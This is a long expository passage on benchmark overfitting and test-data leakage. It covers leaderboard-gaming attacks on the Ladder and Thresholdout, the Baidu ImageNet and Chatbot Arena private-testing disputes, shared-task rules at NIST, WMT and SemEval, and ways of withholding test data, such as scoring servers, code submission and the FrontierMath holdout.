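Zheng also objects to the amount of test data the Ladder needs. The cube root in the bound implies that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about a million test items, but this leaves out the constant and the logarithm. With both included, Zheng's inequality requires about 15 million items for 1,000 submissions from one account at 95% confidence. This is an upper bound, and Zheng notes that the Ladder may do better in practice.

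The automatic margin also has a weakness. A competitor can submit a list of yes-or-no answers, then swap a "yes" with a "no", one pair at a time. If both changed answers were wrong before, the loss falls by 2/n. Because the two lists differ on only two items, the required improvement is about 1.4/n, so the Ladder publishes the new score. The competitor keeps the swap and tries another pair. Changing one answer at a time wouldn't work, because a gain of 1/n only equals the margin.

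A leaderboard that hides scores can still leak labels if it shows exact ranks. Zheng describes a competitor with two accounts, one of which submits the other's answers with one answer changed. Whichever account ranks higher has the right answer to that question. By switching between the accounts, the competitor can eventually get every answer right. A leaderboard should therefore show close competitors as tied.

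Chaibub Neto and Hoff's team found that the Ladder is especially vulnerable when the test set is small. Their attack builds a model one feature at a time:

1. Submit a separate model for each feature in the data.
2. Find the last submission that improved the published score. Its feature fits the public test data well, perhaps only by chance.
3. Submit models that combine this feature with each of the others, find the last improvement again, and repeat.

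One simulation of this attack used 120 samples, about 40 of them in the public part, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 1. After ten rounds, the public leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, although the model was worthless. The attack took almost 10,000 submissions, so even a generous cap on submissions would have stopped it.

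Hardt found another attack, in which a competitor who is sure of some answers deliberately gets them wrong at first, then corrects a few more in each submission. The corrections keep improving the score, so the Ladder keeps publishing it, and the competitor can use the changes to learn about the uncertain answers. Hardt responded with the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise to both the comparison and the published loss. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this improves the error bound from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^(2/5).

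In Hardt's simulations, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n made the majority vote mostly ineffective. On a 4,000-item test set, that standard deviation is 4.7 points, far more than the gap between most adjacent entries on a leaderboard. Competitors can also average out the noise by submitting the same predictions repeatedly. Chaibub Neto and Hoff's team, who proposed their own noisy version of the Ladder, therefore say that organisers still need to cap submissions or reject near-copies.

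### Thresholdout

The Ladder gives a score only to record-breaking systems, but an analyst may have other questions for the test set, such as whether a particular feature is useful. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for this purpose. The analyst has full access to the training set, but can consult the test set only through the following procedure:

1. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and adds a random number to the threshold.
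2. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as the share of messages that a filter classifies correctly. The procedure computes this average on the training set and on the test set.
3. It adds a fresh random number to the threshold and compares the result with the difference between the two averages.
4. If the difference is smaller, the analyst receives the training average.
5. If the difference is larger, the analyst receives the test average plus random noise. The budget falls by one, and the threshold gets a new random number.
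6. When the budget reaches zero, the procedure gives no more answers.

The paper's introduction describes step 5 as using the training average plus noise, but the algorithm and the proof both use the test average.

Suppose the threshold is four points. If a filter scores 81% on the training set and 80% on the test set, the analyst receives the answer 81%. The analyst already knew that number, and learns only that the test score is close to it. If a filter has memorised its training data and scores 99% on the training set but 80% on the test set, the analyst receives an answer near 80%, and that answer uses up one unit of the budget.

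The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means replacing any single test item would barely change the probability of any answer. A system built from these answers can't depend much on particular test items, so it can't fit their quirks.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, each of m answers is within τ of the true average until the budget runs out. The number of test items this requires is at least on the order of

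(ln(m/β)/τ²) · √B

with a further, smaller logarithmic factor. The part in brackets is what m questions fixed in advance would need, so adaptive questions multiply the cost by roughly √B. Only questions for which the training average is wrong by more than τ/2 use up the budget. The analyst can therefore ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than n².

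They tried Thresholdout on the classifier built from noise, which had scored over 63% on its reused test set. For almost every feature, the training and test correlations were so close that the analyst received only the training value. The chosen features therefore fitted the training set but not the test set. When the analyst asked for the finished classifier's accuracy, its training and test scores differed by more than the threshold, and Thresholdout gave an answer close to the true accuracy of 50%. In another experiment, 20 of the 10,000 features did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

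These experiments used 10,000 test items and less noise than the proof requires. The proof's constants are so large that, by the paper's formula, an analyst who asks 1,000 questions with a budget of ten would need about 70 million test items for every answer to be within five points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings aren't meant for direct use, but the guarantee no longer applies with other settings.

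### Why organisers rarely use these methods

Most competition organisers rely on caps on submissions and a private part of the test set, which together protect the final ranking well enough. The Ladder would mainly improve the public leaderboard, which doesn't decide who wins. Organisers would also have to choose a margin or a noise level, and Hardt notes that there is no standard choice for the Ladder or the Shaky Ladder. Zheng suggests that organisers with a million labelled items might do better to give them to entrants as training data.

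Thresholdout is even less suited to competitions. It needs each system's score on the training data, but entrants usually submit only their predictions for the test items. If all the teams shared a budget, one careless team could use it up.

Overfitting may also be too small a problem to justify these limits, since a later study of Kaggle competitions found little of it in most of them. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because researchers who ignore small differences, and only ask whether a new system is clearly better than the old one, already follow the Ladder's rule without any software.

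The case for these methods is strongest in fields where test data are scarce and tight limits on submissions hold entrants back. Chaibub Neto and Hoff's team argue that an organiser who would otherwise allow three submissions might safely allow 30 with the Ladder, or 300 with their noisy version. These numbers are only illustrations, and the team has no theoretical bound for the noisy version.

### Baidu and ImageNet

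Limits on feedback must also apply equally to everyone. ImageNet's organisers kept the labels of 100,000 test photographs on a server, and each team could submit predictions twice a week. In June 2015 they announced that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the rules would have allowed about 48. The organisers asked the team not to submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months.

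Baidu's team had reported a record error rate of 4.58%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the system's five best guesses. Google's best result was 4.82%. At this error rate, the standard error on 100,000 images is 0.07 percentage points. If the team had tried 200 equally good systems and kept the best, luck would have improved its result by about 0.18 points, or by about 0.06 if the systems' scores had a correlation of 0.9. Picking the best system therefore probably doesn't explain the whole lead of 0.24 points. But the team may have used the scores more effectively than that, and it had about four times as much feedback as its rivals were allowed.

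### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed test set that a company could memorise. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed language models, and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. If two models have scores a and b, the estimated probability that voters prefer the one with score a is

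1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so a model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model under false names and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories. The paper acknowledges that many of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

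Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, just as choosing the winner on a development set does. To measure this, the team secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is within each score's margin of error of about 20 points, but a company could have published only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

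Their simulations gave larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about the size. One part reports about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores.

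A rough calculation supports the smaller figure as an estimate of the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. The simulation also included real differences in quality between versions, which raise the winner's score too, but that part of the gain isn't an error. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

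Even so, a company that can try 27 versions on Arena's voters has an advantage over one that has to choose its entry without their votes. A higher rank may partly reflect more access to the test. Each version also collects requests from real users, which the company can use for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this doesn't show the same gain with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge.

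LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from that policy that allows anonymous tests (Willison (2024)). But LMArena also promised to state explicitly in future that companies could test several versions, so this had evidently not been clear to everyone.

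Meta's published entry caused a separate dispute because it was a version of Llama 4 tuned to please voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and announced that it was adding the publicly released version to the leaderboard (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The rules have since changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, says that all companies may test several versions before a release, within the limits of the system. If a company has tested a model privately, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has received enough votes after release. These votes reduce the excess in the original score that was due to luck. If a model had 3,000 votes when the company chose it and receives 3,000 more, that excess falls by about half.

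Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to set a public limit on how many versions a company could test at a time, such as three. The 2026 rules include neither requirement. Arena still gives companies their test results in confidence, and a company can still test many versions and release only the one voters liked best.

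## The rules and timetable of a shared task

A shared task runs to a timetable. The organisers release the test inputs on a set day, and the teams send in their answers within a few weeks. In the strictest tasks, nobody sees a score until it is too late for teams to change their answers. Arena has no closing date, so a company that dislikes one result can come back with another model.

### Where the format came from

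The shared task format comes from American speech recognition research in the 1980s. *Datasets* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes a "funding winter" in which agencies hesitated to pay for AI research because the field had often promised more than it could deliver. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed stricter measurement as a way out. He had the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, prepare shared datasets, and judged the programme by how well systems did on them. When teams pick their own tests, each can usually find one that suits its system, and a funder can't compare their results. Kenneth Church, a language researcher quoted in *Datasets*, called Wayne's scheme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says that no other kind of programme could have won funding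 at the time, at least in America.

The linguist Mark Liberman gave a similar account in an abstract for the 2011 AAAS meeting. Since 1987, DARPA had organised most of its speech and language research around "common task" problems, each with a formal, quantitative evaluation. It did this at first to guard against fraud. Liberman thought common tasks later had more important effects, making it easier for newcomers to join and helping researchers learn from each other faster.

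The first tests, in March 1987, were much looser than today's. According to *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987), two teams received recordings of 100 sentences each in the last week of February and were due to report their results at a meeting in March. They could use their own scoring software. The rules forbade optimising a system through "repeated analyses and re-use of the test material", but made exceptions for comparing grammars, algorithms and system designs. Pallett admitted that such extensive use amounted to training on the test material and limited its future value. Three people also visited both laboratories and read 30 sentences each into a microphone, so at least those recordings were new.

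By June 1988, the Bureau had tightened the procedure. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) reports that the Bureau chose recordings no earlier test had used, gave every team the same scoring software, and held back other recordings for later years. Researchers had also noticed that eight of the 12 test speakers appeared in older development data, which teams might have trained on, so they agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that left those eight out.

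Church recalls that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Hourly testing is useful on development data, but repeated use of the official test set would inflate scores, so each official test needed new recordings.

### The plan and the metric

NIST has run evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996. The plan that NIST (2024) published for that year's edition, SRE24, shows how detailed the rules have become. In each trial, a system receives one or more recordings of a person and has to judge whether that person is speaking in another recording. SRE24 had audio, visual and audio-visual tracks.

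The first version of the plan appeared on 10 June 2024, more than three months before the test data. It fixed the task, the training data, the number of entries and the metric. If teams could choose the metric after seeing their results, each could pick the one that made it look best.

For a given decision threshold, the cost of a system's errors is

P(miss) + β · P(false alarm)

where a miss is a failure to recognise the right person and a false alarm is a match with the wrong one. NIST assumes that the person is present in 1% of cases, which makes β equal to 99, or in 0.5%, which makes it 199, and averages the two costs. A system that rejects every trial has a cost of 1. One that misses 20% of the true matches and accepts 0.2% of the false ones has a cost of 0.2 + 99 × 0.002, or about 0.40, at the first setting.

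For each trial, teams submit the logarithm of a likelihood ratio rather than a yes-or-no decision. It measures how much better the recording fits the person in question than somebody else. NIST counts the trial as a match if this number exceeds ln β, which is 4.6 or 5.3. A team whose numbers are all slightly too high gets a worse score, and can't shift the threshold afterwards. NIST also calculates the best score that any threshold would have given, but the official score doesn't use that threshold because it is tuned on the test data. The official audio score is an equally weighted average over eight groups of trials, such as men whose two recordings are in the same language, so a team gains nothing by tuning its system to the most common kind of trial.

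Organisers sometimes make late changes. NIST revised its plan four times, most recently on 7 October, when teams already had the test data. That revision only updated the schedule and clarified the answer format. A change of metric is more serious. In a 2026 task at SemEval, an annual workshop on how well programs handle meaning in language, Gehring (2026) told teams in *Evaluation Phase Starting Now* that the deciding metric had changed, on the day evaluation opened. Teams that had spent three months tuning to the old metric may have chosen the wrong system.

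### Registration, data and a rehearsal

Registration for SRE24 ran from July to September. Each organisation had to accept the rules and sign a data licence, and at least one member of each team had to have taken part in an earlier NIST speaker test. The organisers needed registration to limit entries per team and to exclude any team that broke the rules, though it didn't directly prevent tuning.

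Teams received the training and development data in July. The development set contained recordings of 20 people, with the answers, and came from the same new collection as the test set. The collection consists of phone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English, recorded outside North America. A team that had worked only on American phone calls would have to adjust its system to these recordings, and without a development set it could only do so on the test data. Twenty people can supply thousands of trials, but trials with the same voices are not independent, so a team could easily tune its system to those 20 voices.

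Organisers usually also supply a scoring script, and often a baseline, a simple system for comparison. SemEval's *Call for Task Proposals* for 2026 suggests a baseline better than random guessing or always giving the most common answer. A published baseline makes it harder for a team to report a large gain by comparing its own carefully tuned system with a poorly tuned one.

Next, teams practise on data that don't count towards the final results. SemEval's *CodaLab Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the organisers of its 2017 tasks, asks for a first phase in which teams can check their file formats with the official scorer. A team that found formatting errors during the real test would need extra submissions, which might also give it extra scores. The task that Gehring helped run opened its practice phase in October 2025. It provided a script that checked the format and a site that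 scored answers to the validation set until January.

### Fixed and open training conditions

A team can win a shared task because it has a better method or because it has more data. Organisers have long tried to separate these effects. *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, by Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues, describes a speech recognition test that 11 research groups took in November 1993. In the main condition of its central test, groups could train on anything. They also had to run a second version using prescribed training data, about 62 hours of speech, and a prescribed language model, then a table of how likely words are to follow each other. The first result measured the state of the art, and the second compared the groups' methods for recognising sounds.

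SRE24 made the same distinction. In the fixed condition, teams could train only on the speech collections that NIST listed. This limit also applied to auxiliary programs, such as those that detect speech in a recording, and it ruled out speech models pretrained on other data. Teams could add non-speech sounds, such as background noise, and use any image data. In the open condition, they could use any data, public or private, if they described it. The fixed condition was compulsory in both tracks that involved audio, and the open one was optional.

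The fixed condition guards against leakage as well as unequal resources. If organisers know every recording that teams may train on, they can check that none is in the test. In the open condition, they can't check a company's private recordings, so they depend on the test data being new.

*The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven teams from 26 organisations took part and that unrestricted training data brought significant gains. A single ranking would therefore have rewarded access to data as well as good methods.

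### The weeks with the test data

On 24 September, NIST opened the evaluation period, for which teams received the test recordings without the answers. They had until 25 October to submit results for the fixed condition and until 1 November for the open one. A short window leaves less time to label test items by hand or rebuild a system around them. *Text-dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a challenge without one. It released its training, development and evaluation data on the same day, two months before the deadline, so teams could have the test inputs the whole time they were building their systems.

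During these weeks, SRE24 teams had to process each trial independently, basing each decision only on the recordings in that trial. Otherwise, a system could group the test recordings by voice and use each group as a larger sample of the speaker, or adjust its scores to the average of the test set. Both methods work without the answers, but they require the whole test set at once, so a user with a single recording would not get the same accuracy.

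Whether this rule makes sense depends on how people will use the system. In the main condition of the 1993 test, Kubala and colleagues gave systems the sentences in order and grouped by speaker, to encourage adaptation during the test. A dictation program takes speech from the same person for hours, so the extra information was realistic for that use.

NIST also forbade teams to listen to the test recordings, watch the videos, write transcripts or mark the positions of faces by hand. This ban stops teams from doing what the spam filter's developer did, which was to read the misclassified messages and add a rule about cryptocurrency. Teams wouldn't know which trials their system had got wrong, but they could still learn a lot from listening, for example that many callers were outdoors. They could use automatic tools to extract information, as long as the tools met the training condition, and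 could read each file's technical header.

Each team could register up to three systems per track and training condition, or 18 in all, and had to name one of the three as its primary system. Teams chose without seeing any scores, so they couldn't pick the one that happened to score highest. A team could use another entry for a variant with one component removed, to find out how much that component contributes on unseen data.

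Even when each team names a primary system, luck can still affect which team wins, so a narrow win is weak evidence that the winner's method is better.

### Reports, publicity and the answers

SRE24 teams submitted their system descriptions by 1 November, and NIST released the results on 8 November, but only to teams whose description met its guidelines. Teams had to explain their systems before they knew their results, which made it harder to invent a reason for success afterwards. The description had to list every component, all the training data and the system's score on the development set. A large gap between that score and the test score may mean that the team tuned too closely to the development set, but it may also arise because the two sets contain different people.

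Teams could publish their own results but not compare them with those of other named teams without written consent. They could not advertise their rank, even if they came first. NIST's own report showed the results without names. These limits make tuning on the test data less profitable, though still possible, since a company can't use a win to sell its product. However, readers may not be able to find out which system was best, which they could see immediately on a public leaderboard.

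NIST required every team to send someone to present its system at a two-day workshop in Puerto Rico in December, and would exclude any team that didn't from future evaluations. Questions from ten rival teams are probably a better check than a written report, because people who have worked on the same data for months will notice an implausible result.

The organisers can then release the answers. SemEval advises waiting at least a few days after publishing the results, in case a team reports a technical problem. An organiser passed on this advice in SemEval's *Test phase and organizational info* (2018), where a participant wanted scores for some extra systems before the answers came out. The organiser told the participant that results from systems run after the release would not be official, because they were already "tweaks on the test set".

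Once the answers are public, the test set can serve as development or training data. NIST's fixed training data for 2024 included the test sets from 2016 and 2021.

### Two language tasks

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a translation task for two decades. WMT (2026) released new test documents on 18 June and set a deadline of 2 July. It suggested past years' test sets as development data and recommended the previous year's best open system as a starting point.

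A research community comes to overfit a fixed benchmark when teams start from last year's winner, which may owe part of its lead to quirks of the test set. When the test uses new documents each year, those quirks no longer help, and the score is a fair estimate again. The protection is incomplete because teams can still learn habits that carry over from year to year, such as the kinds of text the organisers choose.

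WMT also differs from NIST in how it scores the entries. People judge the translations, and many of the language pairs have no human reference translation that could leak. Human judges also make it harder to tune a system to the metric. In 2025, the organisers published a ranking based on automatic scores before the human results were ready. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that produce several translations and use an automatic quality score to choose one. Automatic scoring can rate such a system higher than a reader would. In 2026, the organisers decided not to publish an early automatic ranking.

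SemEval's tasks change more from year to year, because different researchers propose them and the workshop prefers new problems to repeats. Many tasks have no old test set to develop on, so their organisers have to supply a development set. All the tasks follow the same timetable. For 2026, SemEval asked organisers for sample data in July, training data in September and test data by 1 December, then opened the evaluation on 10 January. The December date was an internal deadline, which gave the organisers more than a month to find faults before any team saw the test data. SemEval may cancel tasks that run late.

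POLAR, one of the 2026 tasks, covered 22 languages. POLAR's *How to Participate* allows 999 submissions during development but only three during the evaluation, and only the last of those three counts. Each person may join only one team, each team has one account, and nobody may change teams after the evaluation begins, so two teams can't easily pool their submissions.

The rule that the last submission counts works best if the scores stay hidden. A team that could see them might submit two systems, then send the better one again. If the systems were equally good and their errors independent, this would raise the team's score by about 0.56 standard errors on average. In 2017, SemEval showed teams their results immediately but allowed only two submissions, explicitly to stop them from tuning to the test set. In the 2018 task, the scores stayed hidden until the end.

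| | NIST, speakers, 2024 | WMT, translation, 2026 | POLAR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for development | Recordings of 20 people from the new collection | Test sets from earlier years | A development phase with up to 999 submissions |
| Time with the test inputs | 31 days (fixed) or 38 (open) | 14 days | 22 days |
| What counts as the official entry | The system named as primary | The primary submission | The last of up to three |
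| Who or what decides the score | Hidden answers | Human judges | Hidden answers |
| System description | Required before the team sees its results | Required | Required for a place in the ranking |

The POLAR dates come from POLAR's *Important Dates and Task Phases* (2026). A shorter window is not always better, because a small university team with many languages to translate may need the time. WMT extended its window from one week to two in 2025 (WMT, 2025).

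### What the organisers can't check

NIST sends the recordings to the teams, which process them on their own computers. If someone on a team listens to a few hundred recordings one evening, NIST will almost certainly never know. The deadline doesn't prevent this either, because a person who can label 500 emails an hour would get through a test set of 10,000 in 20 hours, well within two weeks.

Training data are just as hard to check. A team's answers don't show what its system learned from, and the team may not know either. If it builds on a language model whose training data are secret, it can't honestly declare that the model wasn't trained on the test documents. A ban on human inspection has also become easier to get around, since a team could have a language model read all the test inputs and suggest changes to the system. NIST's rule about independent trials would forbid that, but NIST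 can't tell from a file of answers whether a team followed the rule.

Organisers can respond by threatening exclusion, as NIST does, though this only deters teams that think they might get caught and want to take part again. They can also ask for evidence. Birzeit University's *Submission Rules* for a shared task forbid teams to inspect or reconstruct the hidden labels, and warn that the organisers may ask for their data and systems. Organisers who have a team's system can at least check that it produces the answers the team submitted, which it would not do if somebody had corrected them by hand.

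Another response is to replace an unenforceable rule with an enforceable one. WMT's constrained track used to be for systems built only from publicly available data and models. In 2026, WMT dropped the limits on training data, except that the data must not prevent a team from releasing its model. Instead, the finished model must have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the team must publish its weights (the values of those parameters). Anyone can count the parameters of a published model and run it on new documents. If it does much worse on new documents of the same kind, something was wrong with the original score. Unlike NIST's fixed condition, however, the track no longer separates good methods from good data.

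The most reliable way to protect the test is not to hand out the test data. Some tasks at PAN, a series of shared tasks on text analysis, accept only software submissions and release the test data after the conference, according to PAN's *Shared Tasks*.

### The case for timed competitions

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle (2025) argue that the rest of AI should test its models this way. They say people want to know whether a language model can handle problems unlike any it has seen. A random split can't show this, because it makes the test items resemble the training items. The test has to be new to the model, but it rarely is when the model was trained on much of the internet. Every major language model they tried had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail.

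Sculley and colleagues therefore propose, as a strict rule of thumb, that a test should count as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. By this rule, no published benchmark with fixed questions can be trusted for long. Other researchers can't repeat a test that nobody may reuse, so the field has to choose between reproducible results and results that are safe from leakage. Sculley and colleagues choose safety from leakage. In a competition, they say, hundreds or thousands of teams attempt the same problem at the same time, while it is still new to all of them. This provides a fair comparison and a kind of replication without using the test twice.

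They describe three designs in which the answers or the questions don't exist when the teams build their systems:

- In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that no laboratory had yet determined. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published results.
- For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems.
- The Konwinski Prize uses the same kind of task as SWE-bench. The organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on software faults that people reported in the meantime.

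These designs solve the memorisation problem that undermined SWE-bench Verified. A model can't have memorised the fix for a fault that nobody had found when its training ended, so the test doesn't depend on a promise from the developer or a search of the training data. This is a very strong argument for testing on data from after the deadline.

The paper is weaker as a case for competitions in general. All 11 people who wrote it did the work at Kaggle, which belongs to Google and earns its money from competitions. The paper gives examples but no measurements showing that competition scores are less inflated than scores from other careful tests. Its examples also include some bad leaks. In a contest to find artificial radio signals among natural ones, the organisers had processed the files one class at a time, so the time stamps revealed the answers. The artificial signals also had a different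 numerical precision, which was enough to identify them. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data and included a graph of it.

A deadline would not have prevented any of these. Sculley and colleagues reply that with thousands of teams looking, somebody soon finds a leak and reports it. That is probably true of large contests with open discussion, but a team that finds a leak can also keep quiet and use it to win. An evaluation like SRE24, with 11 teams, also has far fewer people looking.

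Another objection is that a competition's results go out of date. A method invented a month after the deadline has no score, and if the organisers run it on the old test, the result no longer meets the strict rule. Next year's test may be harder or easier, so a higher score on it doesn't prove progress. Sculley and colleagues answer that combining the submissions to a Kaggle contest hardly ever beats the best one, which suggests that the teams had already got nearly everything they could out of the data. But a method nobody had thought of yet might still do better, because this evidence shows only that the existing entries have little to add to each other.

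Fresh answers can also be unrepresentative. CAFA 5 could score only proteins whose functions researchers published within a few months, and biologists don't choose proteins at random. A system might do well on the popular proteins and badly on the rest. New mathematics problems don't have this limitation, but experts have to write another set for every round.

The rule of thumb is also hard to apply to the strongest commercial models. Kaggle can run submitted models on its own machines without a network connection, but the developer has to hand over the model, and companies that sell access to theirs are unlikely to agree. The alternative is to send the questions to the company's servers, which counts as a leak by the paper's standard. That wouldn't matter for a question like CAFA's, whose answer isn't known yet, but if a mathematics problem already had a known solution, the organisers would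 have to trust the company not to keep the problem.

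## Keeping the test data out of reach

NIST can forbid a team to listen to the test recordings, but the team has the files and NIST can't see whether it complies. An organiser who doesn't want to rely on promises has to withhold some or all of the test data. Withholding more makes the test safer, but the test usually costs more to run and is harder for outsiders to check.

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | Who holds the system |
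|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring server | Everyone | The organisers | The team |
| Code submission | The organisers | The organisers | The team and the organisers |
| Questions sent to a company's model | The organisers and the company | The organisers | The company |
| Sealed computing environment | The evaluators | The evaluators | The company |
| Test items newer than the system | Nobody, until the system is finished | Nobody, until the system is finished | Varies |

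### Public questions and hidden answers

The organisers of PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest in finding objects in photographs, released the answers for their test images up to 2007 and withheld them from 2008 on. Anyone could still download the photographs, run a system on them and upload its predictions to a scoring server, which compared the predictions with the hidden answers and returned a score. GLUE, a 2018 collection of nine English-language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, worked the same way.

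A scoring server needs little computing power because it can mark a file of predictions in seconds, however large the system that produced them. A company can take part without showing its system to anyone. But the organisers receive only a file, and they can't tell whether a program or a person wrote it. One of GLUE's nine test sets has 146 items, so a student could label it by hand in an afternoon. A team could now have a strong language model label all nine sets. Several GLUE tasks also reused older datasets whose test answers were already available elsewhere, so the server did little to protect them.

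Hiding the answers limits the harm from a common accident, in which a program that collects training text from the web also picks up the test questions. The program can't pick up answers that nobody has posted, and a model trained on only the questions gains much less of an advantage than one trained on both.

### Hidden questions and submitted code

To hide the questions as well, the organisers have to run the systems themselves. In 2016, Stanford researchers released SQuAD, a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. They published the training and development sets but withheld about 10,000 test questions. A team uploaded its program to CodaLab, a platform for running research code, and checked there that it worked on the development set. The organisers then ran it on the test set and reported the score. Teams couldn't label the test questions by hand because they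 never saw them. The passages were less secret, since they came from Wikipedia.

TIRA, the platform behind many of PAN's software-only tasks, also guards against submitted programs leaking the test data. A team installs its software on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the organisers' hardware. Before the test data go in, TIRA cuts the machine off from the internet and locks the team out. The organisers then check the output for copied test data before the team gets any of it. Kaggle's code competitions do much the same on a larger scale. Entrants submit a program, and Kaggle runs it on hidden data, normally without internet access and with a time limit of several hours.

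A program that can read the questions may still pass information to its owner. For example, it could crash on purpose if the first question has more than 20 words, and the owner would learn this from the error report. Each submission would reveal only one yes-or-no fact, which is far too little to copy a test of 10,000 questions but enough to learn something about the kinds of questions in it. Organisers therefore still need to cap submissions, including failed ones.

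Entrants can still learn about hidden test questions from their scores. ARC-AGI is a benchmark of small visual puzzles in which a system sees a few examples of a coloured grid being transformed and has to work out the rule. Its private set had only 100 puzzles, and four competitions used the same ones. In 2024 the organisers estimated that they had reported about 10,000 scores on that set to entrants, and warned that this could cause overfitting.

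When teams submit code instead of sending answers to a scoring server, the organisers can keep the programs and run them again years later on new questions. But they have to pay for the computing, and each team has to hand over its system and make it run on the organisers' machines, which the companies with the strongest commercial models won't do.

### Questions sent to a company's model

Anyone who tests a commercial model through its interface has to send the questions to the company's servers, so the company receives every question in plain text. It doesn't receive the answers, but its employees could work them out, and it may keep logs that later end up in training data. Evaluators usually ask the company to agree not to store the questions or train on them, but they can't verify that it keeps the agreement.

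The organisers of ARC-AGI treat a question that has been on a company's servers as partly used up. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public set. The organisers use the semi-private set to test commercial models over an interface, so a limited number of companies have received its questions. The private set stays on Kaggle, where programs run on it offline. The scores shown during the 2025 competition came from the semi-private set, and the final ranking came from the private set. ARC-AGI-3, which followed in 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games and again keeps some of them hidden.

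Having several sets also lets organisers check for leakage, because a system that has learned from the public puzzles should do worse on the others. When the organisers tested OpenAI's o3 on the first version of ARC-AGI in December 2024, it scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles and 75.7% on 100 semi-private ones. The 7.1-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points, so it could easily be due to chance. The semi-private puzzles could also have been harder. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested puzzles on people to make the three sets about equally difficult, so a gap between a system's scores on them is easier to interpret.

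### Who had access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI published in late 2024. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private, so readers assumed that AI companies hadn't seen them. In December, OpenAI presented o3 with a score of just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this until the day of the presentation. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding. This became public after an Epoch contractor complained in a forum post, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

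OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more than its funding. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. Besiroglu had described the holdout set as a way to verify the model's abilities independently, but in January 2025 Epoch was still developing it, so nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to check the 25% score.

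Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that started much of the argument, one commenter wanted the commitment in writing, because breaking a written promise would carry more legal risk if a whistleblower came forward. Even a written promise not to train on the problems would let a developer score ten versions of a model on them and keep the best, or look through them to see which skills the model lacks. Either use would turn the problems into a development set. OpenAI staff denied this too, saying they hadn't used the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way. I have no evidence against that statement, but outsiders can't confirm it.

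A holdout set allows a partial check, because a model that has benefited from access should score higher on the problems its developer has seen than on the held-out ones. The check is weak if the holdout set is small. Suppose 50 of 300 problems are held out and a model solves about a quarter of them. The difference between its two scores has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a company could gain ten points from its access without anyone noticing.

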